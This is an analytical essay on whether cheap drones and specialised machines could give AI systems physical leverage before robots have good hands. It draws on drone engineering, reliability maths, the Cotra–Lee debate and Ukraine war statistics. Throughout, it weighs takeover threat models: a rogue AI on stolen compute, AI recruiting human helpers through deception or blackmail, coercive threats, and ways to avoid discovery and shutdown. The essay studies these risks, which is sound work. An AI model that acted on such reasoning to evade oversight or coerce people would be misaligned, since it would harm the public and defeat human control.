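# Cheap, Expendable Hardware as a Way for AI Systems to Act on the Physical World

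## What the claim says and what it takes to test it

An artificial intelligence (AI) system such as a chatbot or a coding agent produces text, code and commands. These change nothing outside a computer until a person acts on them or a machine turns them into movement, heat or force. Engineers call the part of the machine that does this an actuator. The US standards agency NIST defines an actuator as the mechanism by which a control system acts on its environment, where the controller can be a fixed circuit, software or a human. A single motor is an actuator, and in a looser sense so is a whole device that turns commands into physical effects, such as a drone (an aircraft with nobody aboard) or a laboratory machine that pipettes liquids.

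Many people who think about the risks of AI assume that AI systems will have little physical reach until robots have hands as good as ours. In a research note on robotics, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving wrote that current AI systems, however capable, are "bottlenecked by their need for human hands". General robotics, meaning robots that can do most of the physical tasks a person can, including skilled manual work, would remove the bottleneck. But Coefficient Giving concedes in a footnote that robots far short of an autonomous army, such as a system able to run a biological laboratory by itself, could pose catastrophic risks.

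The claim under examination supports the footnote's position. The claim is that some physical leverage requires only machines that move, look, carry or damage, and that such machines are cheap and already sell in the millions. Physical leverage is the ability to change what happens in the physical world, or to make people act differently because one could do so. If the claim is right, an AI system that could command enough of these machines would have some leverage well before anyone builds a good robotic hand.

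There is little doubt that millions of robots are in use, if drones, self-driving cars and household machines are included. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) counts them this way. It is harder to say how much leverage these robots give. The claim does not imply that drones could replace a workforce or bring about what the researcher Ajeya Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems and machines that could maintain and expand themselves without human labour.

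### Four kinds of physical effect

Whether a machine needs hands depends on what its controller wants done. Useful categories of physical effect are sensing, moving goods, damaging or threatening, and making or repairing.

A security robot that patrols a public space is an everyday example of sensing, and one of the existing uses that Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) list in *Embodied AI*. It needs wheels and a camera. Sensing does not directly change the physical world, but people behave differently when they know somebody is watching. A machine that cannot see where it is going is also of little use for other tasks.

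Package delivery, another use on that list, is the obvious example of moving goods. The journey itself needs no manual work, but the start and end often do. For example, somebody has to find the right item on a shelf, pack it and attach it to the vehicle. A delivery service can therefore fully automate the journey and still employ people all day.

Hardware doesn't need hands to cause damage or pose a threat. If a small drone strays near a runway, the airport may stop flights even though the drone has touched nothing, because a collision is possible and would be serious. Causing harm also generally takes less precision than undoing it, because an engine or a window can be broken in many ways but is sound in only a few.

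Making and repairing things often requires hands. A mechanic who replaces worn brake pads reaches into a cramped space, feels for a seized bolt and adjusts when it slips. A 3D printer or a pipetting machine can work without hands because engineers have arranged for the material to arrive in the same place and form every time, but people still load the machine, clear its jams and repair it. The claim is therefore most plausible for the first three kinds of effect. For the fourth, making and repairing, it covers only work that somebody has already set up for a fixed machine.

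### How a small drone flies

Much of the evidence comes from drones, and their design explains why flying one takes no dexterity. The common small type, the quadcopter, is a frame with four motors, each turning a propeller, and it needs no other moving parts. When all four propellers speed up, the drone climbs. When the rear pair spins faster than the front pair, the frame tips forward and part of the thrust pushes it forward. Two propellers turn clockwise and two anticlockwise so that their twisting effects cancel, and speeding up one of these pairs relative to the other turns the drone left or right.

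The power usually comes from a lithium-polymer battery, according to *Basic Concepts*, part of the manual for PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot. Small circuits between the battery and the motors set how much power each motor gets.

A quadcopter would tumble almost at once without constant correction, and no person could adjust four motors quickly enough to prevent it. An onboard computer called the flight controller makes these corrections. It reads motion sensors, estimates how the drone is tilted and changes the motor speeds to keep it stable. *Multicopter hardware*, a course page from the Swedish technical university KTH, compares the flight controller to the spider in a web.

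The *Nonlinear System Identification Nano-drone Benchmark* (2025) shows how the labour divides on a Crazyflie, a research drone that fits in a palm. A laptop sends only a desired position and heading by radio. A chip on the drone does everything else, 500 times a second. It first compares where the drone is with where it should be, and works out the force **F** that would close the gap. Propellers can push only along the drone's own upward axis, which we can write as the direction **z**, so the chip sets the total thrust to the part of the force that lies along that axis:

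T = **F** · **z**

It then calculates the twisting force needed to tilt the frame towards the required orientation, and the cycle repeats without involving the laptop at any step.

The drone also has a radio link and a camera. The link carries commands up and, on most camera drones, pictures down. A person can steer with two thumbs on a handset or leave the flying to software. PX4 has modes that need no pilot input, such as take-off and return, and it also accepts commands from a second onboard computer. The level at which a person or an AI model commands a machine is its control interface. At the lowest level, the person or model sets individual motor speeds; near the highest, they give only a destination. Hands are hard to automate partly because fingers have many joints and have to respond to contact. A drone in open air doesn't touch anything, and its flight controller keeps it balanced.

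How much skill it takes to fly a drone depends on the task and the control interface. Breaking Defense's *Training, logistics and property accountability* (2026) quotes Colonel Nick Ryan, who directs the transformation of the US Army's drone forces, as saying that flying boxes of rations back and forth "doesn't take a lot of skill and training". He said a soldier who must hit a precise target with a first-person view (FPV) drone needs much more. An FPV pilot flies through the drone's own camera, usually wearing goggles. FPV pilots commonly control how fast the drone rotates and judge its position themselves, which gives them agility but leaves them some of the work that a flight controller could do. Evidence about a cargo drone therefore does not settle much about an FPV drone in a fight.

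### Expendable and attritable

A low price also makes an owner more willing to risk losing a machine. An expendable machine is cheap enough to use once and not recover. An attritable machine is meant to be reused, but is cheap enough that its owner can accept losing many.

"Attritable" comes from "attrition", the wearing down of a force through losses. *Attritable Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Milonas, Knight and Hundman, 2024) traces the word's first use in official US military programme documents to a 1999 report on the Predator, a large reconnaissance drone. *RQ-1A Predator Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) System*, an entry in the fiscal 1998 annual report of DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, calls the Predator attritable because each aircraft cost less than $3.5 million, though few private buyers would call that cheap. It adds that losing one over enemy territory would not give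 away sensitive technology.

The term became common only in the mid-2010s, through an Air Force Research Laboratory project, according to The War Zone's *‘Affordable Mass’ Concept Driving Air Force’s New Advanced Drone Initiative*. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) records that by 2020 the Air Force was suggesting a price of $2 million to $20 million for an attritable aircraft. On the Air Force scale that Milonas and colleagues reproduce, such an aircraft flies between one and 100 times. They also describe a congressional proposal to cap the price of an "expendable" drone that flies alongside crewed fighters at $3 million, though Congress did not enact the cap. "Attritable" and "expendable" therefore describe a price relative to the owner's budget, and an aircraft that an air force can afford to lose may be far too expensive for anyone else.

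Small drones have since lowered the absolute price too. On 10 July 2025 the US Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, signed *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance*, a memorandum that rescinded earlier restrictions on buying and flying them. Hegseth wrote that small drones "resemble munitions more than high-end airplanes" and told the armed forces to account for them as "consumable commodities, not durable property". The order covers drones in the US military's Groups 1 and 2, which weigh up to 55 pounds (25 kg).

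The Marine Corps' *Update to Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Policy* (2025), which puts the memorandum into effect, has the clearest official contrast between the terms. Losing an attritable drone is acceptable, while losing a consumable one is intended. "Consumable" is therefore close to "expendable". The Corps applies the new category to drones that units buy or build themselves, not to its standard-issue reconnaissance and cargo models.

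People may be unwilling to risk even a cheap machine if they can be punished for losing it. Before the change, the Army listed small drones as nonexpendable property, Breaking Defense reported, so a soldier who lost one, even in combat, could face an investigation and a cut in pay. Some soldiers were reluctant to fly them at all.

Lopez (2025) reported in *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* that the Pentagon set aside $1 billion for about 340,000 small attack drones over two years, with the unit price planned to fall from $5,000 to $2,300. At the lower price, $3.5 million would buy about 1,500 drones. They would not do a Predator's job, because small battery drones mostly stay up for well under an hour, while the testers in the 1990s recorded a Predator flight of more than 30 hours. But they would do some jobs, and their owner could afford to lose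 most of them.

US officials have still not agreed on terms for expendable hardware. In February 2026 the Army was deciding whether to classify its new drones as attritable, consumable, expendable or durable. Small Wars Journal's *Addressing and Amending “Attritability” of Unmanned Vehicular Systems* (2026), an essay by James Giordano and John Bitterman, notes that no statute, regulation or formal policy defines "attritable", and proposes a seven-level scale from fully expendable to irreplaceable. They mainly object to judging attritability by unit price alone. If a cheap drone depends on scarce chips or a fragile supplier, its owner can't risk losing it, because a replacement won't arrive in time.

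### Who gives the commands

Three kinds of actor could use cheap machines to gain leverage, and it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about another. The first is an AI system pursuing aims that its developers did not intend, which researchers call a misaligned system. The second is a person who directs an AI system to serve their own aims. The third is an intruder, usually a person but possibly an AI system, who takes over someone else's machines. Accidents, such as a delivery robot knocking over a pedestrian, are a separate subject because they do harm without giving anyone the ability to steer events.

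Most of the evidence concerns machines used by soldiers, delivery companies, laboratory staff and researchers running tests, so it bears only indirectly on a misaligned AI system. The facts about hardware still apply well, since a drone has the same range and lifts the same load whoever commands it. Evidence about access is a poor guide, because a person who buys a drone has a name, a bank account, a delivery address and somewhere to charge the battery, while an AI system would need someone to supply these or a way to manage without them.

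Evidence about drones also doesn't show whether an AI system would pursue unintended aims. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and self-preservation. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible" on that evidence, which is a rating of the evidence's quality and direction, not a probability. No study scored high on external validity, the degree to which a result should hold outside the test that produced it. The review covers models released up to mid-2025, so it may well understate what current models would do.

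### Five conditions

For an AI system to get a particular physical effect out of a particular kind of machine, five things have to be true.

1. The hardware can do the task. It has the range, strength and accuracy, and it works in the weather and surroundings where the task arises.
2. The AI can control it. Sending a drone to a set of coordinates may be easy while working out from a video feed which coordinates to send is hard, so the answer depends on the control interface.
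3. The AI can obtain it, whether by purchase, through access that somebody grants, by intrusion or by persuading a person to help.
4. Someone or something services it. Batteries need charging, cargo needs loading and broken parts need replacing.
5. It survives countermeasures, from radio jamming and physical defences to an operator who notices and cuts off the power or the account.

Failing any one of these conditions prevents the effect, and meeting one is little evidence that the others are met. When a soldier's FPV drone reaches its target, it has met the first condition and, on that occasion, the fifth. But the soldier steered it, an army bought it and somebody charged the battery, so the flight doesn't test the other three conditions for an AI system.

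Expendable hardware makes the fourth and fifth conditions easier to meet and the third harder. An owner who doesn't expect a machine back has no repairs to arrange and can send ten in the hope that one gets through. But the owner needs a steady supply of new machines, and people or equipment to prepare each one. For an army with a billion-dollar order, that is a matter of logistics. An AI system would have to meet the third condition repeatedly, and each purchase or theft would be another chance for somebody to notice.

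## Arguments about how much an AI system needs hands

Whether an AI system could gain enough from expendable machines to justify the risk of discovery is so far mostly a matter of argument. In *Import AI 480*, an issue of a newsletter on AI research, Jack Clark imagines a rogue AI system running on stolen computing power. He writes that to get anything done in the physical world, it must either use robots or find people who will work for it. The claim about cheap hardware is that low-quality robots would be enough.

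The argument for the claim has five premises:

1. Some physical effects give leverage without any skilled handling of objects.
2. Machines that can produce those effects are cheap and plentiful.
3. Several unreliable machines can do the work of one reliable machine.
4. An AI system could obtain and command enough of them, and keep them running, before general robotics exists.
5. Using them would not destroy something that the AI system itself depends on.

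The conclusion is only that an AI system could have some leverage before robots have good hands. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) answers the objection that "AI has no body" in much the same way, arguing that a body widens a system's options but that a system can have influence without one.

Few people would dispute that cheap machines are plentiful, given that the Pentagon is ordering small drones by the hundred thousand. Machines can probably also watch, carry and threaten without hands. People disagree much more about what an AI system could achieve with such machines. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts have not settled which capabilities, at what level, an AI system would need to escape human control. The system would also need access and opportunity, which depend on where people deploy it.

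### When several poor machines can replace a good one

Suppose a firm has to get a printed document to an island by noon and can print as many copies as it likes. It could hire a reliable aircraft, which gets through 99% of the time and costs $1,000. Or it could send cheap drones at $100 each, of which 60% arrive and none come back. (All these figures are invented.)

Assume that the drones succeed or fail independently, so that the fate of one tells you nothing about the others. If each arrives with probability p, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)^n, and the chance that at least one copy arrives is

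P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Two drones get at least one copy through 84% of the time, and five do so about 99% of the time. The firm has matched a $1,000 aircraft for $500.

If there is time to see whether each drone arrives before sending the next, the firm will usually need fewer than five. It takes 1/p attempts on average to get one success, so if an attempt costs c, each success costs

c/p

which here is $100/0.6, or about $167. The same average applies to a firm with thousands of different parcels that can resend the ones that go astray. But a firm with one urgent document can't wait and has to pay for all five drones at once. A low average cost per success can therefore hide a much higher cost of being nearly sure on a particular day.

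Independence is a generous assumption. A storm might ground every drone, or a bug in their shared navigation software might send them all to the wrong island. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that one cause stops many units at once. If it happens with probability q, and the drones otherwise fail independently, then

P = (1 − q)(1 − (1 − p)^n)

As n grows, the second bracket approaches 1, so the chance of success approaches 1 − q. If the chance of a storm is 10%, the chance of success cannot exceed 90%, however many drones are used.

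| Drones sent | Cost | Success if failures are independent | Success with a 10% common-cause failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | 60% | 54% |
| 2 | $200 | 84% | 76% |
| 3 | $300 | 94% | 84% |
| 5 | $500 | 99% | 89% |
| 10 | $1,000 | 99.99% | 90% |

The way past the ceiling is to send something that the storm doesn't stop, such as a boat.

This problem is easy to miss in a record of past flights. Someone who tallied the firm's flights over many days would find that 54% of drones arrived. If they assumed that failures were independent, they would expect all five drones to fail about 2% of the time, when the true figure is about 11%. An average success rate, from a war or a delivery company, is little help in predicting what a large group of machines would achieve together unless we also know how often they fail together.

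Vermeer and colleagues worry that an adversary, or an AI system acting on its own, could exploit a flaw shared by many robots to take control of all of them. But a manufacturer might then be able to fix the flaw with a single update, if the robots still accepted it.

The formulas cover jobs in which one success is enough, but in many other jobs every step has to go right. If a repair has 50 steps and a robot gets each one right 99% of the time, with no chance to correct a mistake, it will finish the repair only about 60% of the time (0.99^50). More robots will help if a failed attempt leaves things as they were, but not if it does damage, such as snapping off a bolt. Using many unreliable robots can therefore work fairly well for looking, carrying and breaking things, but often works poorly for repairs.

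More machines also won't help much if their controller is too slow. In an earlier issue, Clark describes Realtime-Bench, a set of 50 game and web tasks in which delay affects success. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 36% of them when the clock ran normally. When the clock stopped while the models thought, those that reason at length passed closer to 70% or 80%. None of these tasks involves a drone, and a drone's flight controller would handle the fastest corrections. Still, running a schedule of deliveries would probably be easier for an AI system than directing a swarm through events that change by the second. If one model directs every drone, a single misreading of a scene could also make many of them fail together.

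### The case that general-purpose robots are the real danger

Vermeer and colleagues, who work at the US research organisation RAND, argue by contrast that general-purpose robots present greater risks than specialised ones, because a hijacker can do more with them. A hacked Roomba, they say, can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. Their worst case is a robot that combines mobility, dexterous manipulation and enough onboard computing to run artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. Such a robot could move around freely, handle objects and keep running its AI if somebody cut its network connection.

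If they are right, a world with many drones and robot vacuum cleaners but few capable humanoids is comparatively safe, and it makes sense to steer manufacturers towards specialised designs, as they recommend.

But many of their scenarios need no hands. They sort threats by severity, from intimidation to catastrophic damage, and by whether an individual, a group or a state is responsible. Their examples of intimidation include drones that follow people from their homes or workplaces. Hijacked cars could jam the roads, and a large drone could do damage just by crashing. Even in their most destructive example, a coordinated attack on a large port, most of the machines are drones, driverless vehicles and locomotives, and some of these only have to block a road or a railway line. Loading the vehicles that carry things would still usually take hands.

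Vermeer and colleagues attach no probabilities to these scenarios. The scenarios support the view that dexterity adds to what a hijacked fleet could do, but not that a fleet without it could do little. Perlo and colleagues also see the immediate risk of deliberate harm in existing products, and name AI-controlled four-legged robots and driving assistants.

### How long AI systems will depend on people

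The more ambitious an AI system's goal, the more it needs hands. The extreme case is self-sufficiency. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines AI systems as self-sufficient if they could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. They would have to keep the power on and replace worn-out equipment. Eventually they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build facilities to house them.

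Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, thinks this is more likely than not within ten years and possible within five. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens. They debated the question in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in the magazine Asterisk.

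The first disagreement is about what limits today's humanoid robots. Lee blames the bodies, above all the hands, because picking something up without crushing it takes a fine sense of touch. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* reports that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, while the two robot hands it compares have 17 and 94 touch sensors. By its figures, an average man can lift about 20 kg in each hand, compared with 9 kg for NASA's Robonaut 2 and 4 kg for the Shadow hand, which its makers bill as the most advanced five-fingered hand in the world. Better software can't supply the missing strength or sensation, and even a very clever designer needs physical prototypes and months of testing to develop new hardware.

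Cotra suspects that the AI controlling the robots is a bigger problem than their bodies. A reader's reply to the Inference Magazine article makes a good case for taking this seriously, arguing that people can learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot in hours, so a very capable AI system should be able to as well. If so, machines already on sale will become more useful as AI models improve, without hardware changes. The gains will come mainly in jobs that don't need good hands if Lee is right about bodies.

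Repair is a separate problem. Lee imagines a robot whose elbow motor fails after a week, and contrasts it with a human body that can work for decades. Yet Lee, the more sceptical of the two, thinks quantity could make up for poor reliability on a small scale. An AI system that needed only a thousand humanoid bodies, Lee says, could get by with ones that broke down weekly if it kept repairing or replacing them. This would be harder with a larger fleet. If a million robots each broke down once a week, about 143,000 would need attention every day from someone or something with good hands.

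Lee also observes that for most tasks a simpler robot is cheaper and tougher than a humanoid, and can do 90% of the work if a person sets the box of parts beside it. This partly supports the claim about cheap hardware, because machines without good hands can do a great deal, but Lee's point is that they still need a person.

Another argument concerns tacit knowledge, the know-how that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know which settings keep a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra answers that companies will train AI systems on that knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that future systems may be capable enough to read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve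 by trial and error. Lee doubts that automating the work is that profitable, since factories have probably automated most routine tasks already and keep people for when a machine needs fixing.

Cotra asked whether an AI population with millions of robots might need only thousands of humans. Lee thought it would need more, because the awkward jobs are scattered across the world. Even if a robot does 99% of the work, somebody has to be at the mine in Chile, up the telephone pole or in the crawl space under the house. Lee guessed that the number of people needed could be anywhere from millions to hundreds of millions. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions, and would like somebody to map the whole supply chain and count them.

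Nobody has done that count, so both forecasts are educated guesses. But the claim about cheap hardware doesn't depend on which forecast is more accurate. Cotra calls self-sufficiency "a pretty late milestone". Lee accepts that an AI system could in theory run a society of cooperative people who wear cameras and take instructions through earpieces, a decade or more before robots can do everything people do. Even if Lee is right about the 50 years, an AI system could have considerable leverage long before then.

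### Breaking is easier than maintaining

Expendable machines are much better suited to causing damage than to maintenance. Stopping a power station, for example, takes one success, while running it requires many tasks to go right every day.

This is less useful to an AI system than it sounds, because a system that wrecked the power grid or the chip factories before it could repair them would lose the electricity and chips it needs to survive. Cotra writes that AI systems that killed everyone before they became self-sufficient "would be taking themselves down with us". Alexey Turchin argues in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* that people could fight back by cutting off the electricity, which an AI system needs constantly and humans don't. Turchin concludes that an AI system could rule without humans only if it had robotic infrastructure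 that ran without them.

Vermeer reached a similar conclusion in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a Scientific American article about a separate RAND project. According to the article, an AI system trying to cause human extinction would need four things, including the ability to keep operating without human support. In *Why They Disagree* (2025), a map of the arguments about AI risk, one speaker finds hope in this dependence, arguing that if powerful AI arrives before robust machines and then brings down civilisation, the AI will die out and some humans will survive.

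However, an AI system's dependence on people may protect them only temporarily. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI system would be in no hurry once people had lost control of it, and could keep them working until it had built replacements.

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the research group Forethought calls a rough note, estimates how fast robots might multiply. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Forethought thinks the first doublings might take about a year each if cheap and abundant AI labour directed the work. One of its two methods starts from US manufacturing, which in 2022 produced goods worth about half the value of its buildings and machines. At that rate, physical capital would take about two years to reproduce itself. Forethought shortens this to a year or less because automated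 factories could run day and night and be better managed.

The other method starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. The cost of building new factories lengthens that to between one and two years, and savings on human planning and design shorten it to about one year. Both methods assume that AI can already control robots as well as people control their own bodies, and the second also assumes robots that can do every physical task, so both apply only once the problems that worry Lee have been solved.

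If the stock of humanoids doubled every year, it would take ten years to grow from 10,000 to 10 million. Forethought expects growth to speed up, and if the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, the same increase would take a little over five years. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo suggested that superintelligent systems could create a robot economy in months, partly by converting car factories. Lee, by contrast, allows 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion robots that are cheap to run and easy to repair. During any such period, the AI system would have good reason to keep the existing economy intact.

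An AI system that depends on human infrastructure could still do limited damage, or threaten to, because a data centre doesn't need every road, port or office. Holden Karnofsky's 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, describes how a large population of AI systems might secure a "headquarters", property where they could run servers and factories without fear of shutdown. With enough destructive power, they might deter attacks on it as many small countries do now. Karnofsky assumes that the AI systems have human-level skills and are coordinating against humanity, so the essay covers what they could do in that case, not how likely it is.

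For a threat to work, people have to believe it. An AI system that threatened to black out the region where its servers were would struggle to convince anyone, unless it expected its operators to shut it down anyway and so had little to lose. A threat against something it didn't need would be more credible. An AI system's dependence on people and power stations therefore protects better against general destruction than against coercion.

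A reader of Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, has proposed banning humanoids and other robots that can do physical work only humans can do today, so that computers stay dependent on people. Such a ban might delay self-sufficient AI, but drones would still be for sale.

### People as hands

A more obvious way around the lack of robotic hands is to use human ones. Forethought expects this to come first in the ordinary economy because it needs no new hardware. Workers would wear phones or other sensors, and AI systems would watch and advise them in real time. Forethought thinks physical output might rise about tenfold, because workers would become twice as productive, firms would be three times as well run, and the number of manual workers would double as office workers changed jobs.

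An AI system with unintended aims could use the same arrangement. Karnofsky suggests that AI systems might recruit human allies through honest promises as well as deception and blackmail, and that those allies could rent servers and buy property in their own names. To an outsider, they might look like people running an investment business. Clark gives the example of Tactus, a sensor glove from Meta that records how a hand moves and how hard the fingertips press. A rogue AI system might pay people to wear such gloves, both to guide them through tasks and to collect data on skilled handwork. That data could help train robots that might eventually replace them.

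An AI system that can pay or persuade people to act for it may have little reason to use expendable hardware. Unlike a drone, a person has hands and judgement, and can open doors, sign for packages and repair what breaks. Hired workers also don't need a charging station, and they can do the job without knowing who their real employer is.

One reason for an AI system to use machines instead of people is that people can refuse. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are founding a laboratory for the safety of AI in physical machines, write that a military coup now needs the cooperation of thousands of soldiers, whose reluctance is a last check on the plotters. With enough automation, the plotters would need the consent of only a few top decision-makers. The same applies to smaller tasks, since an ordinary person who would deliver a parcel for a stranger may refuse to follow somebody home, while a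 drone can be used for both.

People recruited by an AI system may also report it. If each person independently has a 2% chance of doing so, the chance that nobody in a group of 50 does is 0.98^50, or about 36%, and for a group of 100 it is about 13%. Unlike extra drones, which make it more likely that one gets through, extra accomplices make it more likely that one goes to the police. The risk falls if the work looks innocent, since a courier with an ordinary job has nothing to report. It rises with the seriousness of the task, so machines have the biggest advantage in the jobs that people would find most alarming, although buying machines can also attract attention.

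Cotra thinks the number of people AI systems depend on also matters. While AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, they need something like a working society. If they depended on a few hundred or a few thousand, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors might be enough. Cheap, specialised machines could reduce the number without replacing everybody. Ten people who charge and load drones might do work that would otherwise take hundreds of couriers and lookouts, and few of the ten would have to know what the flights were for.

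An AI system's first physical acts could well be errands that it pays people to run, which weakens the case that it would need expendable hardware to get started. It may still need the hardware for work that people would refuse, report or do too slowly. If a person directs the AI system, that person can buy, charge and load the drones, and mainly needs the AI system to reduce the skill and the number of people that each flight takes.

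## What the Ukraine war records show cheap drones can do

Since Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the two armies have flown millions of small drones. Many of the attack models are expendable, so the war provides real success rates and prices for testing the argument that several poor machines can replace a good one. Damage is the only physical effect this evidence covers in any depth, and people directed the flights.

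### How Ukraine counts hits

When a Ukrainian drone crew hits a Russian soldier, it logs a video of the strike in DELTA, the armed forces' battlefield information system. Brave1, a government-backed defence technology cluster, checks the video. A verified hit earns the unit points, which it can exchange on an online marketplace for more drones, ground robots or electronic warfare equipment. In *Ukraine's drones have inflicted over 300,000 russian casualties* (2026), the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine used these records to report that drones had killed or wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers between 1 January and 25 October 2026. From January to September, the monthly total ranged from about 26,000 in February to 34,000 in March.

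The first total for a month is probably too low. Ukrinform's *У жовтні Сили оборони ліквідували майже 24 тисячі російських загарбників* reports that in November the ministry put the total for the whole of October at more than 41,000 soldiers hit, nearly 24,000 of them killed, and the total since January at more than 320,000 hit. The checkers were probably still working through the videos when the earlier count for 1 to 25 October came out. If that count had been complete, drones would have had to hit soldiers twice as fast in the last six days of the month as in the first 25.

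The counts also come from one side in the war, which has an interest in high numbers. Individual units do too, because they get equipment for recorded hits. Brave1's checks limit false claims, but the points also influence what crews aim at. In autumn 2025 officials doubled the points for killing or gravely wounding a soldier, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A rise in casualties since then may be partly due to crews switching from vehicles to people. But hits that nobody filmed don't count, which makes the totals too low.

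Drones' share of strikes is also different from their share of casualties. In September 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, by then a former defence minister, said that drones carried out more than 95% of battlefield strikes, as Thomas (2026) reported in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*. Their share of Russian casualties that month was much lower, at about 70%, according to Rushton (2026) in *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*. That is 32,739 of the 46,230 casualties that Ukraine's General Staff estimated from all causes. Many strikes hit equipment or positions. UNITED24 Media reports more than 800,000 targets hit in the first half of 2026, over four times the number of soldiers that drones killed or wounded in those months.

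Even the 70% figure is uncertain, because it comes from dividing a count of videos by another organization's estimate. The same calculation for October gives about 84%. Drones may have become that much more important in a month, but a change in how quickly the videos were checked could have had a similar effect.

### How often a drone succeeds

Casualty totals are little help in judging a single drone's effectiveness without the number of drones that people built, launched or tried to launch. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, served for six months in 2024 and 2025 on a Ukrainian FPV team and kept statistics on its flights. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025), he reports that the drone hit its intended target and worked as it should on 43% of those flights.

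Enemy jamming brought down 31% of the flights. Jamming by the team's own side brought down about 3%, and interference from other drones at least another 3%. In about 10% of flights, the drone reached its target but the charge didn't go off. Roughly a tenth failed for other reasons, such as flat batteries and collisions with trees.

The success rate drops to between 20% and 30% when Jajcay includes flights that commanders requested but the team had to refuse because of weather, technical problems or interference. About a quarter of the drones had a fault that stopped them from taking off. If the team could repair none of these, only about a third of the drones it received would have hit anything (0.75 × 0.43).

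One team's experience in one sector might not be typical. Justin Bronk, an airpower researcher at the London defence institute RUSI, is more pessimistic. In his 2025 article for the institute, *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with 'Drones'*, he writes that in most cases only a small fraction of the drones Ukraine launches reach their targets, and that fewer still do decisive damage. The article gives no figure for that fraction.

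Newer figures are closer to Jajcay's. According to h.ua's *Жовтень став рекордним для Сил безпілотних систем України* (2026), Ukraine's separate military branch for drones, the Unmanned Systems Forces, flew about 151,500 strike missions in October 2026 and hit 64,807 targets, or 43 targets per 100 missions. The match with Jajcay's 43% is probably a coincidence, because the branch includes some of Ukraine's best drone units, and a reusable drone that drops munitions might hit more than one target on a flight.

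Long-range attack drones do much worse. *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*, by the US think tank CSIS, estimates that a Russian Shahed drone costs about $35,000 and hits its target less than 10% of the time, so each hit costs more than $350,000. CSIS still rates the Shahed as the most cost-effective munition in Russia's strike arsenal.

Drones in this war also often fail together. If each flight had an independent 43% chance of a hit, five flights would produce at least one hit 94% of the time. But when enemy jammers were on, Jajcay writes, FPV operations became "effectively impossible", so sending more drones did not help. Weather can have a similar effect. *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that the Unmanned Systems Forces counted 688 Russian casualties on 12 November 2026 and 437 the next day, when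 Russian troops attacked under fog. Fog is a textbook example of a common-cause failure, though the 36% fall may have had other causes as well.

### Drones and dollars per casualty

According to the Australian Army Research Centre, seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022, and by 2025 more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million FPV drones a year. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine puts the industry's capacity in 2026 at more than 8 million, though actual output may be lower.

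Armies fly far fewer drones than Ukraine reports producing. Ukrainska Pravda's *Around 60% of frontline strikes carried out by drones* (2025) cites an earlier estimate by Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, that each side used 4,000 to 5,000 FPV drones a day. At that rate, each side would use about 1.6 million a year, a little over a third of Ukraine's reported production. Faulty drones, training and stockpiles may explain some of the gap.

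The best single month for a calculation is October 2026, because h.ua gives the Unmanned Systems Forces' strike missions and casualties together. The branch counted 16,796 Russian soldiers killed or wounded, so

151,500 strike missions ÷ 16,796 casualties ≈ 9 missions per casualty

Jajcay's estimate for the materials used in one FPV flight is about $500. At that price, nine flights cost $4,500.

Other reasonable ways of counting give quite different answers. Most of the targets the branch hit were not soldiers, so arguably not every flight should count toward the casualties. If soldiers are as easy to hit as other targets, each one takes only about 2.3 flights (151,500 ÷ 64,807). The highest estimate below instead counts every drone, including those that never took off, because somebody had to pay for them all. It divides ten months of production at full capacity by the 320,000 soldiers hit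 from January to October.

| What is counted | Drones or flights per casualty | Cost at $500 each |
|---|---|---|
| Only flights aimed at soldiers, October 2026 | 2.3 | $1,200 |
| All strike flights, October 2026 | 9 | $4,500 |
| All FPV drones built, at the 2025 rate | 12 | $5,900 |
| All FPV drones built, at full 2026 capacity | 21 | $10,400 |

A reasonable estimate is about nine drones and $4,500 per casualty, with a plausible range of 2 to 21 drones and $1,000 to $10,000. The range is wide partly because reusable drones fly some strike missions, so nine missions may use up fewer than nine drones. The estimate also assumes $500 per drone, which is an old price for a basic model. Jajcay notes that FPV drones cost twice as much if they have night vision or trail a fibre-optic cable to avoid jamming. The estimate also excludes the crews' pay, their training and the reconnaissance drones that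 find the targets.

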